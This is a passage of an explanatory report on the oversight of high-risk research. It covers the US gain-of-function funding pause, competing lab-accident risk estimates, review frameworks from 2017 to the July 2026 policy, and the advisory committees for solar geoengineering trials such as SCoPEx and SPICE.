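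The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby, who supported the pause, counted more than 250 active NIH projects on these viruses. The letters therefore reached about 7 percent of those projects.

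Some scientists who accepted the need for a risk assessment still opposed stopping work during it, because this would damage laboratories' funding and scientists' careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the researchers could do any other work on infectious disease in the meantime. This answer suits a large laboratory better than a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one project, especially since the pause lasted more than three years. Lipsitch and Inglesby also acknowledged that some letters might have stopped work outside the official definition, and wanted the NIH to clarify the boundary quickly.

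The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. In December 2017 Francis Collins, the NIH's director, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So many exceptions suggest that the original definition was too broad. The NIH also had a great deal of discretion, because it paid for the research, decided which projects the pause covered and chose which to exempt.

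Critics argue that the pause should have covered an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Others say the study did not make a virus more transmissible, and the NIH reportedly concluded that it did not meet the criteria. The definition depended on what an experiment could "reasonably" be expected to produce. Applying such a rule requires a forecast, and people who disagree about the danger will often disagree about the forecast too.

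The pause could not stop privately funded or foreign research. In 2023 the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Fouchier had money from the European Union as well as the NIH, so the US government could withdraw only part of his funding. Scientific American published a commentary arguing that other countries would be watching what a major funder did. That may be true, but Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that countries usually learned of such work abroad only when a journal published it, so nobody could easily tell whether the pause was influencing other countries.

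### Two estimates of the same risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought an assessment should produce numbers, and gave an example for contagious bird flu. They multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, then by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

- **Infection.** Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels. These laboratories had operated for 2,044 laboratory-years in total, which gives about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. The true rate at level 3 must be higher, because the 2,044 includes laboratories at other levels.
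- **Escape.** Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated what would happen after a worker caught a contagious flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby took from this a 10 to 20 percent chance of wide spread, and used 5 to 60 percent to cover simpler models as well.
- **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. The virus might kill anywhere from 1 to 60 percent of those infected.

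At the low end, the expected deaths per laboratory-year are

0.002 × 0.05 × 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 1,700,

and at the high end

0.002 × 0.6 × 0.38 × 7 billion × 0.6 ≈ 1.9 million.

Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the range as 2,000 to 1.4 million. Most of the spread comes from not knowing how deadly the virus would be. They also put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their factors give about 17 million, which is the figure that fits their result.

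In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, Fouchier started from the same accident reports and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. He argued that national averages did not reflect the precautions in Rotterdam, where staff handled the viruses only inside airtight cabinets. The upper end of his estimate of the annual probability is about 40 million times lower than the upper end of the other estimate, and the difference comes from eight steps in the calculation.

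| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Could records have tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting fewer than one infection, because none of the four involved a virus | 4 | Yes, given laboratory-years for each containment level and type of pathogen |
| Ten people with access, when the average laboratory had 34 | 3.4 | Yes, by checking whether infections rise with staff numbers |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Partly, by comparing incidents at different laboratories |
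| Vaccinating staff | 3 | Partly; clinical trials are better evidence |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Partly, from how often staff notice exposures |
| Vaccinated and treated staff release less virus | 100 | No, this needs clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Partly, from how often staff notice an infection before it spreads |
| Viruses adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | No |

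Fouchier did not estimate a death toll, but he considered tolls in the millions or billions unrealistic. Even if an escape killed 1.6 billion people, the worst case in the other calculation, his probability would imply only about 0.05 expected deaths a year.

### Which assumptions held up

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, published in the same journal on the same day, Lipsitch and Inglesby first objected to Fouchier's use of zero. If nobody has seen an event in a given number of laboratory-years, the upper limit on its true rate, with 95 percent confidence, is three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15 percent, hardly lower than the 0.2 percent they had started with. The real limit is higher still, because many of those laboratory-years involved only bacteria. Virus infections had also occurred in or from high-containment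 laboratories in several other countries, including Singapore and the United Kingdom.

They called the factors of 10 for better facilities and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought clinical evidence supported a five- to eightfold reduction for vaccinated and treated staff, not a hundredfold one. They also accused Fouchier of counting vaccines twice, since many workers in the original accident data had already been vaccinated against the pathogens they handled.

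The most damaging objection is that some infections go unnoticed. Quarantine and emergency drugs work only if staff know that something has gone wrong, and in most past laboratory infections investigators could not identify a direct cause. If staff missed one infection in ten, quarantine could not lower the risk by more than a factor of about ten, however strictly the laboratory enforced it. Staff would not be given the drugs after a missed exposure either. Fouchier multiplied the effects of these protections as if they failed independently, but one mistake could disable several of them. The CDC accidents exposed another gap. They began when staff sent out material they wrongly believed was harmless, and precautions in the original laboratory do not protect the people who receive it.

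Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord and colleagues on the chance that the argument behind a risk estimate is wrong. If there were even a 1-in-1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure was right for Fouchier's laboratory, the annual risk would be at least one in 10 million, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's upper figure.

In April, Fouchier (2015) answered another critic in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*. He agreed that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. He did not withdraw his conclusion that the risk was negligible.

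His figure is not believable as a probability, but the opposing estimate may not fit his laboratory either. Lipsitch and Inglesby based it on an average for American laboratories handling many kinds of pathogen, and they listed better containment among the reasons their result might be too high. The risk at a well-run laboratory probably lies between the two figures, but the public data were not enough to determine where.

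Better records could have narrowed the gap. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to break down its incidents by containment level, which would have given an actual rate instead of a minimum. The existing reports left the risk of spread uncertain. Merler and colleagues cite 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010, of which 11 involved infections, none of them passed on to anyone else. But 11 infections without onward spread are compatible with a chance of spread as high as one in four, and none of the 11 involved a virus. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* had already called the risk of catching flu in a laboratory unknown and suggested a large study of workers' blood, which might reveal unreported infections.

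Records of accidents could not settle whether a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people. Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he now thought it unlikely to spread as efficiently in humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also weaken the case for the research, which was meant to help health officials recognize dangerous viruses in nature. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by a factor of four, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be wrong. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) later compared 240 estimates of transmission and found that spread among ferrets explained 66 percent of the variation in spread among humans. Ferrets are therefore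 a useful but imperfect guide, so it is hard to dismiss either the danger or the value of the work by pointing to the differences between ferrets and people.

### The Gryphon assessment

During the pause, the NSABB had to advise on the design of an independent assessment of risks and benefits, and then recommend how the government should evaluate proposals, according to its draft report (NSABB, 2016). The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* put the value of Gryphon's contract at $1.1 million.

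Rocco Casagrande led the eight-month study and presented it to the board in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes a sequence of models. One traced how equipment failures and human mistakes could combine to infect a worker or let a virus out. Another simulated whether an infection would start a local outbreak and whether health authorities would contain it. A third estimated the toll if the outbreak spread around the world. Gryphon ran the accident models many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

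Gryphon reported how the risk from altered viruses compared with the risk from natural ones, rather than the risk obtained by multiplying the results. It estimated that only a minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would lead to a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. A flu virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic flu and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits that Gryphon considered carried less total risk than the natural 1918 flu.

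Laboratories already worked with the 1918 virus, but nobody had established that the risk of doing so was acceptable, so a result below that level did not show that a new risk was acceptable either. The right decision also depends on the absolute risk. A strain ten times as risky as a natural one might raise the annual chance of a pandemic from one in a billion to one in 100 million, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

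The NIH had asked for an absolute probability. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, explained that Gryphon could not provide one because too much data was missing. Human error dominated the risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one source that measured human error directly in biological laboratories, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took the other error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no complete system for recording laboratory accidents, and the government did not know how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

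Some readers used Gryphon's work to produce absolute figures anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used it to estimate an annual chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that an accident in this type of US research would cause a pandemic. It then multiplied by two for deliberate misuse and by four for research in other countries, to reach 0.016 to 0.8 percent. Its starting range implies a lower risk than Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.01 to 0.1 percent, because theirs was for a single laboratory and this one covers the whole country. But even the low end of that range is hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure. All of the paper's estimates are subject to the same gaps in the data that had made Gryphon reluctant to give an absolute figure.

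Gryphon also compared the benefits of gain-of-function research with those of other research. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for this comparison, arguing that the money would otherwise pay for safer work that might be just as useful. Gryphon contacted every author who had published an argument in the debate and tried to confirm or refute each claim. Casagrande judged some altered coronaviruses critical for developing animals in which to test treatments, and thought other methods could also help in designing vaccines and drugs. These distinctions are reasonable, but Gryphon did not turn them into an estimate of lives saved. The board therefore could not subtract the risks from the benefits, because it had only a relative measure of risk and a verbal account of benefits.

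Both camps could find support in the results. Defenders of the research could point out that most altered strains seemed less dangerous than one already in laboratories. Critics could answer that the exception, a contagious flu with a high death rate, was the kind of virus that had started the dispute. Lynn Klotz, a critic at an arms control organization, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages and so confined himself to the chapter on accidents.

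Gryphon's assessment was more independent than the collider panels' had been, since its staff did not need the experiments to go ahead. But Gryphon worked under contract to the agency that funded the research, and it interviewed only people who did the work to learn how laboratories operated. Casagrande said this was because nobody else knew those details. Outside reviewers can question what researchers report about their own laboratories, but they can't easily check it without accident records.

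### The board's advice and the end of the pause

In May 2016 the NSABB recommended extra review, before funding, for the small subset of experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly contagious and highly dangerous to people. Gryphon had singled out a closely matching combination, and NSABB records confirm that its assessment informed the board's evaluation. The assessment probably helped the board narrow the category from everything the pause had covered.

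There is less sign that Gryphon's assessment affected whether the work would resume. The government had promised to lift the pause once it adopted a new policy, and neither it nor the board had said what level of risk would be too high, so no result from Gryphon could automatically have kept the pause in place. Ritterson and Casagrande regretted that, without absolute numbers, arguments about the acceptable level of risk had distracted from the policy questions. But how much risk to accept was arguably the main policy question, and better data would have informed the answer without settling it.

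The board also recommended a national database of accidents and near misses. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted it to resemble the system that US aviation regulators set up after an airliner crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread through the industry. The two also suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking, about a thousandth of the infectious disease institute's budget. The White House guidance of January 2017 on how agencies should set up new reviews did not mention the database.

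On December 19, 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system for reviewing such proposals one at a time, and the NIH lifted the pause. The department was the only federal agency to set up a process under the guidance. When its reviewers began work, they still didn't have the accident data that Gryphon had lacked, and they had no stated limit on the risk they could accept.

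## Standing review boards: gain-of-function research since 2017

A review board judges proposals one at a time, so a funder can refuse a dangerous experiment without stopping the research around it. Someone must first recognize that a proposal needs review and refer it. The members then compare it with a standard and either advise the funder or decide themselves. A board never sees the proposals that nobody refers. If its standard is vague, it may treat similar cases differently, and if it keeps its reasons secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The US system that replaced the funding pause in December 2017 had all of these problems.

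### Three reviews in five years

Under the 2017 framework, the NIH and the health department's other funding agencies had to refer to the department any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely among people and to cause severe illness or many deaths. It counted as enhanced if somebody had made it more transmissible or more harmful to those it infects. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. The department reviewed each proposal's risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the funding agency did not have to follow.

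By January 2023 the department had reviewed three proposals, all from the NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The number may be low because the definition was narrow and some researchers stopped proposing such work after a three-year pause, or because the NIH failed to refer most of the proposals it should have.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not rule that out. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), it found that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so officials could read the phrase differently and the department could not be sure it was seeing everything it should. GAO also found that the framework did not fully meet five criteria it had used for nuclear safety and other fields where unlikely accidents can do great harm: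 overseers should be able to carry out reviews, give key information to those most affected, have enough experts, be separate from the organizations they oversee, and have the power to enforce their rules.

The department did not tell the public who carried out the reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* describes GAO's recommendation to publish who took part and what expertise they had. There are ordinary reasons for confidentiality. A grant application contains ideas that competitors could copy, a detailed safety review might help someone make the virus, and reviewers of controversial research may face harassment. These are good reasons to remove a laboratory protocol from a published decision, but weaker reasons to hide the reviewers' names or their main grounds for approval. Outsiders need the names to check for conflicts of interest, and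 the grounds to see whether anyone answered the strongest objections.

### The dispute over COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic made this system a national political issue. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, where a virology institute had studied bat coronaviruses partly with NIH money. Some people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory, while others think people caught it from animals. The review system lost trust either way, because the NIH had both funded the Wuhan work and judged whether it needed extra review.

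One experiment drew particular criticism. According to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, it produced a SARS-like virus with 10,000 times its initial viral load. The NIH said the experiment had not received extra oversight because the result was unexpected. The Wuhan institute refused the NIH's request for the complete laboratory notes. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the bat viruses in the Wuhan studies as distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so these studies do not show where the pandemic began. The episode exposed a weakness in the framework, which depended on what officials anticipated before the work started.

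The argument was still going on in 2026. In July, Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH's infectious disease institute, declined to answer dozens of questions at a Republican-led Senate hearing, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, whether or not they have done anything wrong. A published record of who had assessed the Wuhan grant, and on what grounds, would have let senators examine the decision without relying on an official's testimony years later, though it would not have revealed the origin of the virus.

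### New rules, then a suspension

In February 2022, the government asked the NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, to evaluate the framework. In a draft report the following January, the NSABB (2023) warned that focusing on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, much as it had recommended in 2016, could lead officials to overlook other research with pandemic potential. A virus that kills only 0.5 percent of the people it infects would still kill 15 million if it infected 3 billion.

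In May 2024 the White House released a broader policy that combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with those for dual-use research, meaning work whose results could also help someone make a weapon. More studies would need special review, including some that threatened crops or livestock. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had supported the 2014 pause, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

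The new policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. In June, the NIH told institutions how it would suspend or terminate such projects. Several experts thought the order's wording was so broad that it could stop useful, fairly safe studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The replacement policy took more than 14 months.

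### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. Making the agent's effects more harmful. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.
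2. Disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective.
3. Making the agent resistant to medical or agricultural treatments, or harder to detect.
4. Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse.
5. Changing which species or tissues it can infect.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.
7. Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or the loss of trade in an important crop. The term "biological agent" covers almost any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, so without this second condition the ban could apply to a laboratory that adapts a mild virus to infect mice.

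The policy also has a category of "potential" dangerous research, which agencies may fund after an independent body has reviewed it. Whether research falls into this category depends largely on how likely one of the outcomes is.

| What scientists expect | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| An outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely | No special review |
| An outcome has a "non-trivial" likelihood | Possible after independent review |
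| The work seeks or achieves an outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so | Prohibited, if serious consequences could follow |

The policy gives no numbers for "non-trivial" or "substantial". It also uses likelihood to decide which projects need review, which is a poor way to find tail risks. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a virus that would kill 20 million people if it escaped, and the chance of escape is also 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 20 deaths, but experts might call the dangerous result highly unlikely and exempt the experiment from review.

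The footnote on mirror organisms does not specify how much of the research leading up to them should stop. Work that might lead to a mirror organism could fall under the "potential" category, and the review body would then have to decide case by case which work should stop.

### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants to find out how easily a bird flu virus becomes resistant to a common drug. Her results could warn doctors when the drug is about to stop working. Under the 2017 framework she would probably have avoided departmental review, because drug resistance alone makes a virus neither more transmissible nor more virulent. Under the new policy, her proposal would go through these steps:

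1. She compares her plan with the seven outcomes and finds drug resistance among them. If she seeks a resistant virus that could cause serious harm, the government cannot fund the work. She therefore switches to a weakened laboratory strain and attests in writing that the project is only potentially dangerous.
2. She and a university committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.
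3. The NIH checks her attestation. If it is considering funding the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, then sends both to the national review body.
4. The review body recommends whether to fund the project and may suggest changes to the experiment. It should reply within 90 days "to the extent practicable".
5. If the NIH funds the work, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.
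6. In the second year, some of her virus unexpectedly becomes able to infect a new kind of tissue. If the work may now fall under the ban, she must stop immediately and notify the official, the committee and the NIH within 24 hours.

The last step addresses the weakness that the Wuhan experiment exposed, because it also covers unexpected results. It still depends on the virologist recognizing such a result and reporting it, even though reporting it may end her project.

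Whether the policy allows her first step depends largely on how an official interprets it. A strict official could say that she is still seeking resistance and that even a weakened strain might reveal mutations useful to someone else, while a lenient one could point out that the policy does not prohibit developing medical treatments. The policy is also inconsistent about her plan to reduce the risks. Under its definitions, such a plan is not a way to allow potentially dangerous research, but elsewhere the policy allows such research once the review body has examined the plan.

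### The national review body

A single body will serve all federal agencies. Its members will be government officials and outside experts in fields including microbiology, medicine, laboratory safety, ethics and law enforcement. It must provide their names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. The report may leave out security-sensitive, commercial and personal information. Over time, researchers will learn much more about what the body's vague terms mean if it explains its reasoning in these reports than if it only lists approvals and refusals.

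The "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, some members will be officials, and its recommendations are advisory. The president's office must approve all implementation plans. Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, during a declared emergency or when national security requires it, but only if the potential benefits exceed the risks. They must therefore reach that conclusion before the review, which should be testing it.

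The power to audit is the biggest improvement over 2017. Each year the body may, but does not have to, audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which researchers state that their work does not fall into the dangerous categories. Even at the maximum rate, a false attestation has a 75 percent chance of escaping an audit. But auditors can use a random sample to estimate how often attestations are wrong, which was impossible with the three referrals under the old framework. If they checked 1,000 attestations and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 0.3 percent.

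Violations can cost a researcher or institution its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for new life-science funding. Institutions must also accept that compliance affects whether the government pays them, which makes them easier to sue if they make false statements. Failing to recognize an unexpected dangerous result can also bring penalties. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to report borderline work as potentially dangerous, since doing so may mean only paperwork and a few months' delay. If many do, the review body could receive far more proposals than it can assess in 90 days. Other researchers may choose a different subject.

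### Private laboratories and computer models

The ban applies to federal money. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must also look for potentially dangerous research it does with other money and report it every year. The policy only encourages companies without such funding to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could affect later funding applications. One privately funded laboratory told the CDC that it planned to combine the original SARS virus with the one that causes COVID-19, but U.S. Right to Know reports that the government would not otherwise have known. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work would require new legislation.

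The ban also doesn't cover using computer models to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. This boundary is easy to apply, and a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But the policy counts dangerous information as a possible harm of laboratory work, and a published design could give the same information to someone who would never submit a proposal.

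The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently signed a letter asking lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. Screening can catch some designs when someone tries to make them. By July 13, 2027, federally funded scientists will have to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, under separate NIH guidance issued in November 2026.

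### Arguments over the policy

ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective sets of rules with "a single, clear standard", and that impartial public review will restore trust. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, says some research is too dangerous to pursue. Under a ban, reviewers also don't have to weigh risks against benefits, which the NSABB had been unable to do quantitatively during the funding pause.

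Microbiologists disputed that the standard was clear. Their professional society, ASM (2026), supported strong oversight but called the difference between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. It warned that broad definitions and heavy penalties would stop work needed to prepare for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into detecting and treating disease.

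The government's policy creates a single standard but does not make it clear. Even Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter controls, shared the concern about its wording and was uncertain what the policy would do in practice. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

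### A list of pathogens or a list of outcomes

The separate Federal Select Agent Program, which remains in force, sets special rules for laboratories that hold any pathogen on an official list. Researchers can quickly check whether the rules apply. But officials can list only agents they already know about, and the same virus may be harmless in one experiment and dangerous in another. Listing a new pathogen can also interfere with the response to it. GAO reported that health officials worried about adding the COVID-19 virus because hospitals and testing laboratories would have faced extra reporting and inspections, and the law limits emergency exemptions to 60 days.

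A definition based on outcomes can cover an unfamiliar virus, a previously harmless bacterium or a mirror cell. But like the funding pause, it requires someone to predict the result of an experiment, and scientists often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. Researchers, universities and funders may all make the same wrong prediction, so having all three review an experiment may provide much less protection than it seems to.

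Outcomes are therefore a better basis for deciding what to review than for deciding what to ban. A needless review delays a project by a few months, but a mistaken ban can end a useful project, and a researcher who misjudges where the ban begins may lose five years of funding. The policy uses the same seven outcomes for both purposes. It would be easier to follow if the government kept the broad definition for review and published specific examples of banned experiments, adding more as the review body decided cases.

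### Whether the system is running

The policy sets two deadlines for guidance. Department heads have 180 days to issue guidance for their own departments, including changes to funding terms. Funding agencies have 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, uses the 120-day deadline, so that deadline applies to laboratories waiting for instructions. Counting from July 20, the review body was due by October 18 and the guidance for institutions by November 17. The departments' own guidance is due by January 16, 2027.

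As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced the review body's members, and the body may not exist yet. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still showed the NIH's guidance as pending the day before it was due, and the NIH does not appear to have published it since. Under the policy, the suspension continues until the review body and the guidance are both in place, so some projects that the NIH flagged in mid-2025 have been waiting for about a year and a half.

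## An advisory committee for a single experiment: solar geoengineering trials

In 2019 Harvard University appointed a committee to judge a single experiment, a balloon flight that would spray a little mineral dust into the stratosphere. The review body in the new US pathogen policy, by contrast, will judge proposals from many laboratories. A committee for one experiment can study it closely, question the researchers and ask them to change their plans. But it has no earlier cases to follow, so its members must write the rules before applying them. It may also be the only place where people who oppose the whole field can make their case.

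### A few kilograms of chalk

The Harvard project was called the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. Its balloon would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and possibly other materials. This was too little to change the climate. Talati (2025) points out in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that a typical plane flight releases more. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, several billion times as much as the balloon would have carried, and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

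Opponents feared what the experiment might lead to. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification*, releasing particles every year on the scale of a large eruption could in theory cool the planet by up to 1°C, and some experts think that would cost as little as $20 billion. The cooling would be uneven and might shift monsoons, damage the ozone layer and cause conflict between countries that gained and those that lost.

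Governments might also rely on cheap cooling and postpone cutting emissions. This is hard to test, and the board notes that not all studies predict it.

Stopping could be dangerous too. Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If spraying offset 1°C of warming for 50 years and then stopped, most of that warming could arrive within a decade or two, which is too fast for many species and farmers to adapt. Researchers call this termination shock, and the board warns that it could include the loss of thousands of species and many human lives. But a shock would happen only if everyone stopped spraying for months, and countries could keep spare aircraft to prevent that. The danger is greatest if a war or an economic collapse ends the spraying and leaves nobody able to restart it.

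### The slippery slope

These dangers count against a balloon flight only if the flight makes large-scale use more likely. Critics argue that it would, because a successful trial trains specialists, attracts money and makes the next, larger trial seem normal. There is also no obvious point where experiments end and deployment begins, because the effects on the climate become measurable only at a scale that already affects other countries. The National Academies' *Climate Intervention* (2015) quotes two scholars, Parson and Ernst, who expected no "clean boundary" between governing research and governing deployment.

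The SCoPEx team's own aims partly supported the critics' case. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory running the project, hoped it would increase support for further field experiments and help develop ways to make solar geoengineering more effective. Harvard wanted it to contribute to an international research program.

Supporters answer that research can also end in a decision to stop. A trial might show that a material damages ozone, or that it clumps together and falls out of the air too quickly. Without such results, a government desperate after a terrible heat wave might deploy something untested.

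Both arguments are about small changes in the probability of a distant political decision. Suppose a badly planned deployment would kill 10 million people. On average, a trial would cause 10 deaths if it raised the chance of that deployment by one in a million, and save 10 lives if its results lowered the chance by the same amount. Nobody knows whether a trial would be more likely to raise the chance or lower it.

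### SPICE and its stage gates

According to Physics Today's *Geoengineering researchers ponder ethical and regulatory issues*, Britain's Royal Society called for a code of practice as early as 2009, and committees of the British and American legislatures endorsed the Oxford Principles, five conditions drafted by a group of scholars. Under these principles, geoengineering would be regulated as a public good, the public would take part in decisions, researchers would publish their results, independent experts would assess the effects, and rules would be in place before anyone deployed the technology.

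Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a publicly funded British project, soon tested these ideas. Most of the project was laboratory work and modeling, but its engineers also wanted to fly a balloon on a one-kilometer hose over a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump up at most a bathtub or two of water. They hoped to learn how such a hose behaves in the wind, as a step toward designing a 20-kilometer version.

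The research councils that paid for SPICE made the flight pass a stage gate, a point at which a project has to satisfy outside reviewers before it gets money for the next step. The panel asked whether the team had:

1. identified the risks of the flight and made them acceptable;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
3. explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. described possible future uses and effects, with a way to keep reviewing them;
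5. found ways to understand what the public and interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel was broadly satisfied on the first two points and asked for more work on the other three. This division was sensible because the last three concerned the path from trial to deployment. The research councils postponed the flight that September, and more than 50 organizations signed a letter demanding its cancellation.

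In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the flight. He said this was mainly because there were still no agreed rules for outdoor trials and because two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on a similar delivery system before the project began. The patent gave some of those involved a possible financial interest in deployment, though it did not make the water more dangerous. The panel had not known about the patent when it reviewed the flight. Harvard's committee later made financial interests one of its four reviews.

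### How Harvard built its committee

Researchers first proposed SCoPEx in 2014. A propeller-driven balloon about 20 kilometers up would spray a thin plume of particles, then turn back and fly through it while instruments measured how the particles spread and reacted with the air. Computer models of solar geoengineering depend on these processes, which laboratory tests reproduce only partly.

Harvard took some care to keep the researchers from choosing their own advisory committee. Three outside experts searched for a chair without significant ties to the team. One was from Stanford, one was from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and one had retired from a national laboratory. They then helped the chair find members, and Harvard's dean of engineering and vice provost for research made the appointments. The members were unpaid. They could deliberate in private but had to publish their formal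 findings, including any dissent.

The committee was more independent than either collider panel, but not fully independent. Frank Keutsch, the principal investigator, helped set its terms, and Harvard's own solar geoengineering program paid its expenses and offered up to $335,000 for workshops and reports.

The committee could only advise. Harvard promised to answer the committee's recommendations publicly and not to start field experiments before responding to its first report. Harvard also said it would change, delay or cancel the experiment if going ahead would "imperil" its goal of an international research program. This is a strange standard for a dispute over whether such a program should exist, because people who opposed the program had no reason to accept its survival as the test.

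The members had to invent their own procedure. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired or co-chaired the committee for a time, describes four reviews in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*.

- The financial review looked for conflicts of interest, such as a researcher who might profit from deployment.
- The technical and scientific review covered the safety of the equipment and whether the results would be worth having.
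- The legal review asked which laws and permits applied.
- The review of societal engagement asked whether the team had talked with people who had an interest in the work, and how their views would affect its plans.

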